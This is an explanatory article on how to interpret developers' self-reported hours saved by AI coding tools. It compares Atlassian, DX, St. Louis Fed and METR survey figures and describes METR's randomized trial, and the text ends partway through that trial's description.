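# Hours per week that developers say AI coding tools save them

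## What "hours saved per week" asks a developer to estimate

"Hours saved per week" is a survey measure of how much AI coding tools help software developers. The tools write, explain and debug code, and some, called coding agents, carry out multi-step programming work on their own while the developer does something else. Companies and researchers ask developers how much time the tools save them in a week, then publish the average or the share who report saving more than a certain amount. The answers are self-reported estimates that nobody has checked against measured working time or a comparison group.

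The results for 2025 are hard to reconcile. Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, reports in *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) that 68% of developers said generative AI saved them more than ten hours a week. DX, a company that measures developer productivity, put the average at 3.6 hours. METR (2026), a research nonprofit, ran a trial that randomly selected the tasks on which experienced developers could use AI, and reports that they were slower with the tools of early 2025 than without them.

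Hours saved are hard to report partly because a developer has to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. If she finished a feature in three hours with AI, she knows, at best, only about those three hours. She never observes the counterfactual, because she built the feature only once. A weekly figure adds up many such estimated savings, and some of them should be negative. When Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, some said they spent significantly more time on tasks where they used Claude, mostly because they had to debug and clean up its code.

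A developer has to rely on her memory of how long such work used to take, and for regular users that memory is getting old. The 349 technical workers METR surveyed in early 2026 had used AI for programming for 19 months on average. Anthropic asked its staff to recall their productivity a year earlier and warned that memory distorts such answers. Habit may distort them too. One developer in METR's late-2025 study said that doing too much work the old way was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. That describes how working without AI feels now, which could be quite different from how long the work took when developers normally did it that way.

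### Two readings of one answer

Even a developer with a perfect memory would have to decide which work to imagine doing without AI. Suppose she works W hours a week and says AI saves her H of them.

She may be thinking of the tasks that filled her week before she had AI. On this old-tasks reading, work that used to take W hours now takes W − H, and the speedup (old time divided by new time) is

W / (W − H).

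Or she may be thinking of what she actually did this week. On this new-tasks reading, the week's work took W hours and would have taken W + H without AI, so the speedup is

(W + H) / W.

For a 40-hour week with 10 hours saved, the speedup is 40/30, or 1.33, under the old-tasks reading and 50/40, or 1.25, under the new-tasks reading. The gap grows with the number of hours saved. At 20 hours, the speedup is 2 on old tasks and 1.5 on new ones. Only the old-tasks reading limits how many hours a developer can report, since nobody can save more than 40 hours on work that took 40.

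The formulas make the new-tasks reading look more cautious for a given H, but the same developer will give a different H depending on what she has in mind. METR (2026) illustrates the difference with an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests (packaged code changes submitted for review). Each document or pull request takes an hour without AI. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents, and the engineer still divides the day equally between them.

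| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Work to be timed | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 8 pull requests |
| Hours without AI | 8 | 12 |
| Hours with AI | 6 | 8 |
| Hours saved | 2 | 4 |
| Speedup | 1.33 | 1.5 |

Over five such days, the engineer could accurately report saving 10 hours or 20, even though the AI is equally good in both columns.

Careful wording can settle which reading applies. For the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), economists reminded workers of the hours they had worked the previous week, told them to imagine that week without generative AI, and asked how many additional hours they would have needed to do the same amount of work. This wording specifies the new-tasks reading. When a survey asks only about hours saved, each respondent chooses a reading, and the published average mixes two quantities. METR guesses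 that respondents to Anthropic's staff surveys tend to think of their new tasks.

### Work that nobody would have done by hand

The new-tasks reading overstates the benefit of AI whenever people use it for things they would otherwise have skipped. Say a developer spends an hour having an AI tool build a dashboard that would have taken her two days by hand. On the new-tasks reading, she has saved nearly two days. But she didn't build the dashboard before she had AI, presumably because she had better uses for two days, so the tool didn't save her that time.

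The old-tasks reading, by contrast, understates the gain because it covers only the work she used to do and misses what she gains by moving time to tasks that AI has made faster. METR concludes that the gain in value, meaning how much more useful work a person produces with AI, lies between the two readings. In the example of the engineer's day, it ranges from 33% to 50%, depending on how well extra pull requests can substitute for documents. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

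The range can be very wide. In METR's more extreme case, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The speedup is then 67% on old tasks and 200% on new ones, and the value gain is 124%. In an eight-hour working day, the engineer saves a little over three hours if the estimate is based on old tasks and sixteen hours if it is based on new ones.

METR derives this ordering by assuming that people divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI speeds up each task. Real people go by the speedup they perceive, and they may also use AI because they expect to get better at it. METR accepts that such factors could reverse the order in practice.

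Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, the mathematical companion to METR's note, use the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people would never have done when it took longer but do a lot of once AI makes it quick. They show that the new-tasks measure can overstate the gain in value from such tasks by an arbitrarily large factor. For example, one of them began building apps for his own use when Claude became able to produce a working one from a single request. Cutting months of effort to minutes felt like an enormous gain, but he had done almost no personal programming before. They take this as evidence that the apps were worth little relative to the time they would once have taken. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, describes spending five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would otherwise take eight hours. By that count he does sixteen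 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but he estimates that his productivity has much less than doubled.

Anthropic's staff estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work, such as interactive dashboards, documentation and exploratory experiments. They also said they used Claude in 59% of their work, so these extra tasks would make up about 16% of everything they did. This figure is rough, since it relies on people at an AI company estimating what they would have done without AI. But a sixth of the week is enough to change an answer about hours saved, because developers are likely to imagine these tasks taking the longest without AI.

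Some of this work is useful. Documentation that nobody would otherwise have had time to write may save a colleague an afternoon. But the hours such work would have taken by hand are a poor guide to its value.

### Asking about value instead of time

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and asked each of them about both time and value. Academics and PhD students were the largest group (129), followed by software engineers (87), researchers (71) and founders or managers (48). To measure speed, METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. The median answer was 3x.

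Three other questions concerned value, which METR defined as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". One asked how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but no AI, the team would have to hire to replace them. The third asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The medians ran from 1.4x to 2x depending on the wording. METR had designed the third question so that its answer would be roughly the reciprocal of the answer about months, and was surprised to find a meaningful discrepancy, so respondents evidently had no settled estimate in mind.

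METR had expected estimates of speed to be higher than estimates of value, and gives an example of how easily this can happen. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the working week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI speeds up nothing else. The week's speedup is then 0.9 + 30 × 0.1, or 3.9x, even though all of the gain comes from one small website. Because of examples like this, METR was surprised that the gap between the two medians was not larger.

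Converted to hours, a 3x speedup in a 40-hour week means 80 hours saved on the new-tasks reading and about 27 on the old-tasks reading. Even a 1.4x gain in value implies that the week's output would have taken 16 more hours without AI. All three figures are far above DX's average of 3.6 hours. The tools had improved by 2026 and METR's respondents were an unusual group, which must explain some of the difference, but people probably also answer differently when asked for a multiplier instead of a number of hours.

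One weakness is the convenience sample, which METR recruited through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's professional contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, compared with a far higher share of its staff and their networks, and it paid about 70% of participants. A selection effect could easily have distorted the results, because the people who took part may differ systematically from those who didn't. Someone who finishes a long questionnaire about AI may well have thought about it more than most people, or hold stronger views.

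METR's staff reported the lowest value gains of any subgroup. They knew of METR's earlier finding that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up, and METR leans weakly towards thinking that this made their answers more accurate. It could also have made them overcorrect, or AI may help less with their kind of work.

METR also examined the seven respondents who put their gain at 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. It could inspect public output for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the value they added. Two other accounts did not match its understanding of what coding agents can do. A fifth respondent seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in speed or volume than in value. The last two gave too little detail to judge. These seven cases are weak evidence about the median respondent.

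METR nevertheless recommends that AI companies run surveys of this kind, because the alternatives have limitations too. Scores on standardised tests of AI systems, called benchmarks, often overstate what the systems achieve in ordinary use. Usage data from millions of people show what they do with AI, but not what they would have done without it. Randomized trials address that question directly, but they are expensive, and their cost rises as working without AI takes more extra effort. A survey is cheap, covers many kinds of work and can run inside a company that would not allow outside experimenters. METR's main advice is to define the quantity carefully, preferably as value, and to ask managers or productivity researchers about employees' gains instead of asking the employees. Managers can't observe what would have happened without AI either, but they are at least judging someone else's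 work.

### Who uses the answers

A company that pays for AI tools can easily convert hours into money. ITPro reports that Atlassian's 2025 survey put the cost of developers' wasted time at $7.9 million a year for a company with 500 developers. Multiplying hours saved by the hourly cost of a developer gives a similar estimate of the return on AI spending, but any ambiguity in the hours makes that estimate ambiguous too.

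Economists use the answers to estimate AI's effect on output. In the St. Louis Fed's November 2024 survey, workers who used generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their work hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Averaging these savings over all workers, including non-users, and applying a standard model of production gave an estimated 1.1% rise in productivity across the economy. The bank later revised its 2024 survey results because the order of the questions had changed. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of all US work hours that workers say they save with generative AI rose from 1.6% to 2.2% between roughly late 2024 and mid-2026.

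AI companies and forecasters want to know how much AI speeds up AI research itself. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR (2026) found that the company had based this conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that a fourfold productivity gain from Anthropic's Mythos model, if real, would radically shorten its author's forecast of how soon very powerful AI will arrive.

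Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses self-reports as a cross-check. She starts from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, and estimates that this would require a boost to researchers' labour of about 10x, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report about 12x. The match is encouraging only if the staff meant, as she does, that they get ten days of their ordinary work done in one. If they meant how much longer this month's tasks would have taken by hand, the gain in her sense could be much smaller. Thomas Kwa of METR starts instead from the amount of code merged per contributor at Anthropic, which by the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its 2021–2024 level. Assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and allowing for low-value code, he puts the gain from coding agents at about 2.5x.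 Anthropic's own staff survey had a median of 4x in March 2026, which Kwa says should be discounted because it is self-reported.

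## Atlassian's surveys: over ten hours a week for 68% in 2025, for 26% in 2026

Atlassian's 68% comes from an online survey that the market research firm Wakefield Research ran for it from 13 to 23 March 2025. The 3,500 respondents worked in the US, Australia, France, Germany, the UK and India. Half were development managers or more senior, and half had more junior titles. Atlassian asked about time saved across the whole working week, not only on coding, and published the developers' answers in five brackets. The first two columns below give those answers, and the last two use them to estimate an average.

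| Hours saved per week | Share of developers | Assumed hours | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 4 | 1% | 2 | 0.0 |
| 4–10 | 31% | 7 | 2.2 |
| 11–20 | 46% | 15.5 | 7.1 |
| 21–30 | 19% | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| Over 30 | 3% | 35 | 1.1 |

Atlassian did not publish an average, but a rough calculation from its brackets gives about 15 hours a week. This assumes that everyone is at the midpoint of their bracket, and that the top bracket averages 35 hours. Even if everyone were at the bottom of their bracket, the average would be about 11 hours, three times DX's 3.6.

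Atlassian (2025) announced that 99% of developers saved time with AI. That is the share who chose a bracket starting at four hours or higher, so almost every respondent claimed to save more than DX's average developer. No published bracket is specifically for people who saved nothing or lost time.

### What ten hours would require

About 22% of developers said they saved more than 20 hours a week, over half of a normal 40-hour week. Even if they spent the saved time on new tasks, their week's work would have taken more than 60 hours without AI.

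Atlassian cites a February 2025 survey by IDC, another market research firm, which put writing code at 16% of developers' time, or 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week.

Suppose coding took a developer 6.4 hours a week before AI. Even if AI did all of it instantly, she would have to save another 3.6 hours, or about 11% of the 33.6 hours she spends on other work, to reach ten. If AI halved her coding time, she would save 3.2 hours there and need another 6.8 from her other work, or about 20% of it. To reach the estimated average of 15 hours with coding time halved, she would have to cut her other work by 35%.

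The claim is easier to believe if the 6.4 hours a week are spent coding with AI. A developer who saves ten hours on coding alone would then have needed 16.4 hours to write the same code by hand, so AI would make coding about 2.6 times as fast. To save 20 hours, it would have to make coding about 4.1 times as fast. Many developers already had AI tools in February 2025, so IDC's figure could describe weeks with AI, weeks without it, or a mixture.

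Developers also use AI outside coding. In Atlassian's survey they mentioned searching for information, testing, documentation, automating workflows and using a chatbot as a sparring partner. Searching for information ranked first, though the five were close. It was also the biggest source of wasted time in the same survey, and Atlassian remarks that one would expect AI to have reduced it. The ranking doesn't show whether it did, because searching could take much less time than before and still be the largest waste. An average saving of 15 hours a week would still require large savings in work outside coding.

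The 16% figure is also old, and was probably too high by May 2026, when SiliconANGLE's *Devs are spending only 16% of their time coding* (2026) still used it and credited it to Atlassian's findings. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, with 95 people answering both times. 82% of participants reported spending less time writing code.

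### What the margin of error leaves out

Atlassian gives a margin of error of ±1.66 percentage points for the full sample. For the 1,750 respondents below manager level, it would be about ±2.3 points. These margins cover only chance differences between a random sample and the population. They don't account for developers misjudging how long their work would have taken without AI, which could be a far larger error.

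They also don't allow for a selection effect. Wakefield invited people by email, and Atlassian does not report how many of them took part. The respondents seem to have been unusual, since 98% said their organisation used or planned to use an internal developer platform, a central place where developers find their company's tools and services. Perhaps Wakefield mostly reached people at large, well-equipped companies, or respondents tended to say yes. Either could also raise the reported savings.

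Atlassian treats the managers' answers as agreeing with the developers', since 70% of managers said AI saved their developers more than a quarter of their time. Elsewhere, the report describes this result as 70% of managers saying that their team "as a whole" saves ten or more hours a week, which for a team of eight could be little more than an hour each. Atlassian probably meant the first version, since a quarter of a 40-hour week is ten hours. But managers probably learn about these savings largely from their developers, so their answers only weakly confirm what developers reported.

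### The supposed rise from 2024

Atlassian's 2024 survey asked developers how helpful AI tools were in improving their productivity, not how many hours the tools saved, though Atlassian presents the 68% as a big jump from the year before. Atlassian (2024) ran that survey with DX and Wakefield and had more than 2,100 respondents. Of those who answered the question, 30% said the tools were not at all helpful, 32% slightly, 22% moderately, 11% very and 5% extremely.

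Atlassian and the trade press have since drawn four different figures from these answers:

| Figure | What it supposedly measures | Answers that add up to it |
|---|---|---|
| About two in three | No significant productivity gains | Not at all, slightly (62%) |
| 54% | No significant benefits yet | Slightly, moderately |
| 38% | Any time saved at all | Moderately, very, extremely |
| 46% | More than ten hours saved a week | Not at all, very, extremely |

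TechRadar's *AI is helping developers save time* and ShiftMag's *The Number One Productivity Killer for Devs?* both give 46% as the previous year's equivalent of the 68%. No set of adjacent answers adds up to 46%, so someone most likely subtracted Atlassian's 54% from 100%. The remaining 46% combines the developers whom AI had helped most with those it hadn't helped at all. Only 16% had called the tools very or extremely helpful, and they hadn't said how many hours they saved.

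The 38% is misleading too, because it leaves out the developers who found AI slightly helpful. If they saved some time, the share saving any time could have been as high as 70%. Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* (2026) still compares 38% in 2024 with 99% in 2025 as if the two questions were the same.

Developers probably got more out of AI in 2025 than in 2024, when nearly a third of them said it didn't help at all. The change of question is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the two surveys can't show how many hours the average saving rose by.

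### Hours saved and hours lost

In the 2025 survey, half of the developers also said they lost more than ten hours a week to inefficiencies, and 90% said they lost at least six. Finding information was the top cause, followed by new technology, switching between tools, a lack of clear direction, working with other teams, and technical debt (past shortcuts in the code that make it harder to change).

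Atlassian argues that these losses cancel the savings, leaving developers "right back where we started". It says that companies spent money on coding assistants even though coding was never what slowed developers down, and that their leaders then took the savings for granted and left the real obstacles in place.

The two percentages can't show that savings and losses cancel out. Since 68% of developers saved more than ten hours and 50% lost more than ten, between 18% and 50% must have done both. Even within that group, the net result could go either way, because a developer who saved 25 hours and lost 11 would count towards both percentages, as would one who saved 11 and lost 25. Calculating a net figure would require each person's savings and losses, and Atlassian published only the separate totals.

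Its estimate that lost time costs a company with 500 developers $7.9 million a year has a similar problem. It assumes that every developer loses ten hours a week and earns $63,333 a year, but only half of the respondents reported losing more than ten hours. By the same arithmetic, saving 15 hours per developer each week would be worth nearly $12 million a year.

Even with each person's answers, it would be wrong to subtract all the losses from the time saved. Suppose a developer lost ten hours a week to poor documentation and vague instructions before she had AI, and she still does. If AI saves her ten hours on other work, she is ten hours better off. Much of the friction Atlassian describes is of this kind. In the 2024 survey, when developers were much less positive about AI, 69% already lost eight or more hours a week to inefficiencies.

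Any time lost because of AI should be subtracted from the time it saves, and there may have been some such losses by 2025. Atlassian's *How AI is shaping developer productivity* puts the share of developers losing time to inefficiencies at 50%, up from 33% a year earlier, apparently using the ten-hour threshold for both years. New technology and switching between tools also entered the top five causes, and AI tools could have contributed to both. But Atlassian didn't ask how much of the lost time was due to AI.

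Atlassian's argument is more useful as advice about what to improve next, since a company that has already sped up coding may have more to gain from fixing its documentation. Atlassian has a commercial interest in that advice, because it sells software for documentation, search and developer platforms, and the report recommends several of its products.

### The much lower figure in 2026

Atlassian published its next survey in October 2026. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), only 26% of developers now said they saved ten or more hours a week, and just 28% noticed clearly less friction than before AI. Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), a Swiss account of the same survey, gives the first figure as 25% and the sample as more than 1,100 professionals and about 400 leaders.

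Inside IT reports that 87% of developers still agreed that AI helped them write and ship code faster. Harris (2026), in *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’*, describes the gains as mixed and developers as increasingly frustrated. These results are compatible, because a developer who writes code faster and saves three hours a week can still be frustrated that it isn't more.

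The 42-point fall is too large to be chance, because sampling error on the difference would be about three or four points with samples of this size. The cut-off can't explain the fall either. The 2025 figure excluded people who saved exactly ten hours, and the 2026 figure apparently includes them, which should have made the 2026 figure higher.

A changed question or sample could explain a lot of the drop. Atlassian had already replaced its question once, between 2024 and 2025. The 2026 sample was less than half the size of the 2025 one, and leaders made up roughly a quarter of it instead of half. The smaller share of leaders matters little if the 68% and the 26% both describe developers only, but the mix of countries or companies may also have changed. Inside IT does not give the wording of the question, the answer brackets or the name of the survey firm. Unless those match the 2025 survey,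 the drop from 68% to 26% can't be read as a trend, just as the earlier rise can't.

Another possibility is that developers' baseline has shifted. After a year or two with AI, a developer may compare this week with last year, when she already had it, and report only the additional saving. This would lower the reported savings even if the tools had improved. Atlassian's results don't show whether this happened. METR's respondents still reported large speedups in early 2026, so long use evidently doesn't always lead to small estimates.

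Atlassian blames friction for the drop. Inside IT reports that 72% of respondents agreed there was more friction than before AI, but that may be a misreading. This 72% and InfoQ's 28% add up to exactly 100%, so the 72% may be everyone who did not notice clearly less friction, including people who saw no change. Searching for information slowed down 51% of developers and meetings slowed down 50%, but both were problems long before AI and can't by themselves explain why AI saves less time than it did in 2025.

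The extra work of checking AI output may better explain the drop. In the 2026 survey, 65% of developers reported extra effort to review AI-generated code, and InfoQ says engineering leaders spend even more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. Vella and Blincoe also found that engineers' work was shifting from creating software to verifying it.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses work records instead of anyone's estimates. It covers 300 million events, including code changes, task tickets and calendar entries, from 718 companies. The companies adopted AI tools at different times, so the study could compare how work changed at companies that had just adopted them with how it changed at companies that had not. Both coding assistants and coding agents made coding more productive, but not all of the gain showed up in the companies' output.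 With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

This makes it likely that review uses up part of the time developers save on writing code, though it doesn't show how many hours each of them loses. In 2025, about 26% of developers saved more than 19 hours a week, assuming that answers were spread evenly within the 11–20 bracket. For only that 26% to still save more than ten hours in 2026, everyone's saving would have to shrink by about nine hours. Review could therefore explain the whole fall only if each developer spent over a full working day more on it every week, even though the tools were getting better.

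Other surveys don't show such a large drop. DX reported an average of 3.9 hours in early 2026, up from 3.6 the quarter before, and the St. Louis Fed's estimate for all US workers also rose. So extra review is probably real but not enough to explain the drop, much of which probably comes from how Atlassian asked or whom it asked. Atlassian's 2025 figure is also harder to reconcile with DX's than its 2026 figure is, because it implies an average of at least 11 hours, while the 2026 figure implies only that the average is at least 2.6.

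## DX's quarterly surveys: about four hours a week, then more

DX sells software that companies use to measure their developers' productivity. It combines records from a client's systems, such as counts of pull requests, with regular surveys of the client's staff. Each quarter it pools the results across clients in a report on AI. Atlassian announced in September 2025 that it was buying DX for about $1 billion, but DX has kept publishing its own figures, which rose in 2026 while Atlassian's fell.

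| Period | Hours saved per week | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | About 2 | Not given |
| July to mid-October 2025 | 3.6 | 58,330 developers at 352 companies |
| Mid-October 2025 to January 2026 | 3.9 | Close to 500 companies |
| April to June 2026 | 6.1 | More than 500 companies |

Tacho reported the first two figures in *AI-assisted engineering*. She noted that savings had stayed at around four hours for about six months while many more developers took up AI. She suggested that delays elsewhere in a company might be limiting the savings, or that developers who had used AI for half a year might find it hard to compare their work with how it went before. In the next report in the series, also titled *AI-assisted engineering*, Reock credited better models and working methods at the end of 2025 for the small rise to 3.9 hours.

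### Three versions of the latest figure

The spring 2026 figure is less certain than the others. Reock gives three versions in *State of AI Impact in Engineering*. In his summary, he puts the average saving at over six hours a week. He later describes heavy users as the ones "tracking toward roughly 6+ hours", and in his closing section he estimates four to six hours for developers in general. DX's press release also applies "over 6 hours" only to heavy users.

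The 6.1 in the table comes from a later newsletter, DX's *AI accelerates output not innovation*, which applies it to developers generally and gives 3 hours for the third quarter of 2025. That rise, over three quarters, fits Reock's remark in a podcast, DX's *AI in engineering*, that savings have grown by about an hour each quarter. But Tacho had reported 3.6 hours for almost the same months of 2025, most likely because DX later switched from the mean to the median. In the PDF edition of the spring report, DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), the chart of hours saved has "median" in its title, and a median will be lower than a mean if a minority of developers report very large savings. If DX did switch, the rise from 3.9 to 6.1 mixes two measures, and the like-for-like rise is from 3 to 6.1.

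If the press release is right instead, and six hours is the figure for heavy users, the average for all developers is probably a little over five hours, because daily users in the two earlier reports reported saving 0.5 and 0.8 hours more than the overall average. Either way, the savings developers report to DX have grown well past four hours. Some of that growth could come from changes in who is surveyed, since DX has added many client companies since 2025.

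### How answer brackets can steer people

DX asks developers how much time they save in an average week "thanks to AI code assistants", and they choose one of six brackets or say they don't know. Atlassian's 2025 question was broader, and its brackets started and ended much higher.

| | DX | Atlassian, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the question covers | AI code assistants | Generative AI in the whole working week |
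| Lowest bracket | Less than 1 hour | Less than 4 hours |
| Highest bracket | 8 hours or more | Over 30 hours |
| Brackets for savings up to 4 hours | 3 | 1 |

The broader question should produce a higher figure, because it also counts savings outside coding. The brackets could widen the gap further, partly because a developer who saves 25 hours gives DX the same answer as one who saves eight. If Atlassian's respondents had reported the same savings on DX's scale, and DX had counted its top bracket as eight hours, their estimated average would have been about 7.5 hours instead of 15.

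That would still be twice DX's 3.6. With an average of 3.6, at most 45% of DX's developers can have chosen its top bracket, even if everyone else saved nothing (3.6 divided by 8). But 68% of Atlassian's developers said they saved more than ten hours. So DX's low ceiling can't explain the whole gap, and the two groups must have given different answers.

Brackets can also change people's answers. In *Response Scales*, Schwarz, Hippler, Deutsch and colleagues (1985) asked 132 German adults how much television they watched a day. Half saw brackets from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The others saw brackets from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". On the low scale, 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% on the high scale. Schwarz and colleagues favour the explanation that few people know how much television they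 watch, so they take the brackets as a hint about what is normal, and those who think of themselves as average viewers pick something near the middle.

Hours saved by AI are harder to estimate than hours of television, because developers have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. A developer with only a vague sense that AI helps a fair amount might choose 2–4 or 4–6 hours on DX's scale and 11–20 on Atlassian's. Those are the middle brackets, and each survey's average is close to them. The difference in scales could explain part of the gap, but neither company has published a test that assigns similar developers to one scale or the other at random.

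Other surveys suggest that the scale alone doesn't determine the answer. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, describes the question behind the St. Louis Fed's estimates, whose answer brackets run from less than one additional hour to more than four. US workers who used generative AI averaged 2.2 hours on that scale in late 2024. DX's developers averaged about two at the time, on a scale that went twice as high. The comparison is loose because the two groups do different work.

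UK government developers who trialled AI coding assistants from November 2024 to February 2025 estimated that the tools saved them an average of 56 minutes per working day (*AI coding assistant trial*, 2025). That is about 4.7 hours in a five-day week, more than double DX's figure for late 2024. Asking about daily savings may produce larger weekly totals, because if someone answers with a good day in mind, that day's savings are multiplied by five. People who were keen on AI may also have been more likely to take up a licence and answer the survey.

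### Savings without recorded use

DX can compare developers' answers with usage logs from tools such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The results for the winter of 2025–26 are odd:

| Recorded use of AI tools | Hours saved per week |
|---|---|
| Daily | 4.72 |
| Weekly | 4.04 |
| Monthly | 3.63 |
| None | 3.34 |

Developers with no recorded use said they saved 71% as much time as daily users. Monthly users' answer of 3.63 hours a week is almost as surprising. DX classifies people by their use over the previous four weeks, and that answer comes to about 14.5 hours over the period. A developer who used AI on three days in those four weeks would have to save almost five hours on each of them. Daily users reported 4.72 hours a week, which is less than one hour per working day.

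Reock takes this as proof of "shadow AI", meaning tools that developers use without their employer's knowledge, often through personal accounts. The survey gives this some support. DX puts people who say they never use AI in a separate group, so the developers with no recorded use have not denied using it. They also estimated that AI wrote 22% of the code they merged, compared with 31% for daily users. But some of the unrecorded use may not be secret, because a developer could have an approved tool that doesn't send its records to DX.

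Alternatively, the answers may depend only weakly on how much people use AI. A developer who has heard that AI saves everyone a few hours a week may choose a middle bracket whether she uses it every day or hardly at all. Her estimate of how much of her code AI wrote could be inaccurate in the same way, so it is poor evidence against this explanation.

A company that blocks personal AI tools and logs all the approved ones could help decide between the two readings. If its developers with no recorded use still reported saving more than three hours, shadow AI could not be the reason. If they reported almost nothing, DX would probably be right about other developers with no recorded use. Researchers could also follow individual developers as they gain or lose access to a tool, and see whether their reported savings change with their logged use.

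DX has better evidence that developers' answers reflect something real. Across more than 500 clients, DX found that "AI output" accounts for 63% of the variation in time saved. It measures AI output by the amount of AI-written code, work delivered by coding agents, and pull requests. But at least until early 2026, DX measured the share of AI-written code by asking developers. Developers who are enthusiastic about AI could overestimate both that share and the hours they save. METR's trial of early-2025 tools found that developers can believe AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down.

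DX also followed the same developers over four quarters, from May 2025 to April 2026. *The AI efficiency plateau* reports that 31% of those who first reported saving under four hours a week later reported saving six or more. Of all the developers who reached six hours, 66% reported smaller savings in later quarters. DX suggests that savings may shrink because AI runs out of easy tasks to speed up, because slow reviews and coordination absorb the gains, or because developers' baseline shifts.

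If people's estimates are rough, chance is a simpler explanation for much of this. Some people would land in the top band by luck in a given quarter, and most of them would report less the next quarter even if nothing had changed. Luck would also explain why people who start at the bottom then move up. The overall average rose during these months, so the 66% can't mean that AI's benefits were fading for developers in general.

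### More pull requests, same share of new features

If developers save time, some of it should show up as extra work. Reock looked for this in *AI productivity gains are 10%, not 10x*, using a sample drawn from 400 companies between November 2024 and February 2026. AI use rose by 65% on average, but pull requests rose by a median of only 7.76% and a mean of 13%. The first 2026 report rounds the result to "10-15%". One developer told DX that a four-day task might now take three days, but that this didn't mean he was shipping three times as many pull requests.

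An increase of this size fits DX's hours quite well, since reported savings rose from about 2 hours a week to 3.9 over roughly the same period. In a 40-hour week, work that used to take 38 hours with AI would then take 36.1, so developers could do about 5% more. If savings had instead risen from 2 hours to the 15 that Atlassian's 2025 brackets imply, they could have done about 52% more. Few of DX's clients saw an increase close to that. DX's clients are different companies from those in Atlassian's survey, and developers could have spent the saved time on other things, but the output data fit DX's figure much better.

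Growth then sped up. Reock reports that the median number of pull requests per engineer per week rose 37%, from 1.42 in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.94 in the second quarter of 2026. DX weights this count by the complexity of the code changes, so that a trivial fix doesn't count as much as a major one. The earlier study used the same weighted measure, according to DX's *New data*, so the weighting doesn't explain why this increase is so much larger. Much of the increase came in the first half of 2026, mostly after the earlier study ended. That study also left out teams that set pull request targets for individual engineers. By October 2026, DX put the increase over a year at 75.5%.

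The reported hours can't explain a 37% rise in the same way. Going from 3 to 6.1 hours saved leaves room for only about 9% more work overall. But pull requests mainly reflect coding, which takes up about 14% of developers' time, or 5.6 hours in a 40-hour week, according to DX's *Current impact of AI on engineering velocity*. Developers who spent another three hours on coding would increase their coding time by more than half, so pull requests can grow much faster than total useful work.

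Pull request counts are an imperfect check for other reasons too. The average pull request grew from 42 to 72 lines of code. The count understates the increase in output if the extra lines do something useful, but if AI just writes longer code for the same job, even a count weighted by complexity could overstate it. Companies may also reward people for their numbers, which Reock accepts could have biased the recent figures. A merged change may still need work later. Developers' confidence that their changes won't break anything fell by 6.1% over the four quarters, and in DX's October figures, the organisations with the most AI-written code waited 105% longer for a first review.

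Pull request counts can also miss real savings. A developer who saves an hour on a design document or a search for information produces no extra pull requests unless she spends that hour coding. She might instead test more carefully or go home earlier.

DX also checks the share of engineering effort that goes to new features instead of maintenance, which was about 57% in the second half of 2025 and about 58% in the first half of 2026. Reock concludes that the saved hours are not yet turning into new value, and suspects that meetings, waiting and other overhead take them up.

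A flat share is weak evidence for that. If a team gets 10% more done and divides its effort as before, it also builds 10% more new features, and the share stays at 57%. Maintenance may grow with the amount of code, which would hold the share down even as the team ships more. The figure also depends on how people label tasks in their tracking software, and Reock notes that teams may be clearing old backlogs without labelling that work as new. To find out whether AI gives customers more, DX would need to count the features teams finish, as Uber has started to do.

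## METR's randomized trials: developers' estimates against measured time

DX can count the work developers deliver, but it can't tell from its records how long that work would have taken without AI. METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, tried to measure this in its 2025 trial and also asked the developers how much they thought AI had sped them up. In 2026, METR knew of no other field experiment that had compared estimates with measurements for the same people.

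### How the 2025 trial worked

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the project had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Developers listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. Because developers had already defined the tasks, they couldn't look more productive just by writing longer code or splitting their work into more pull requests.

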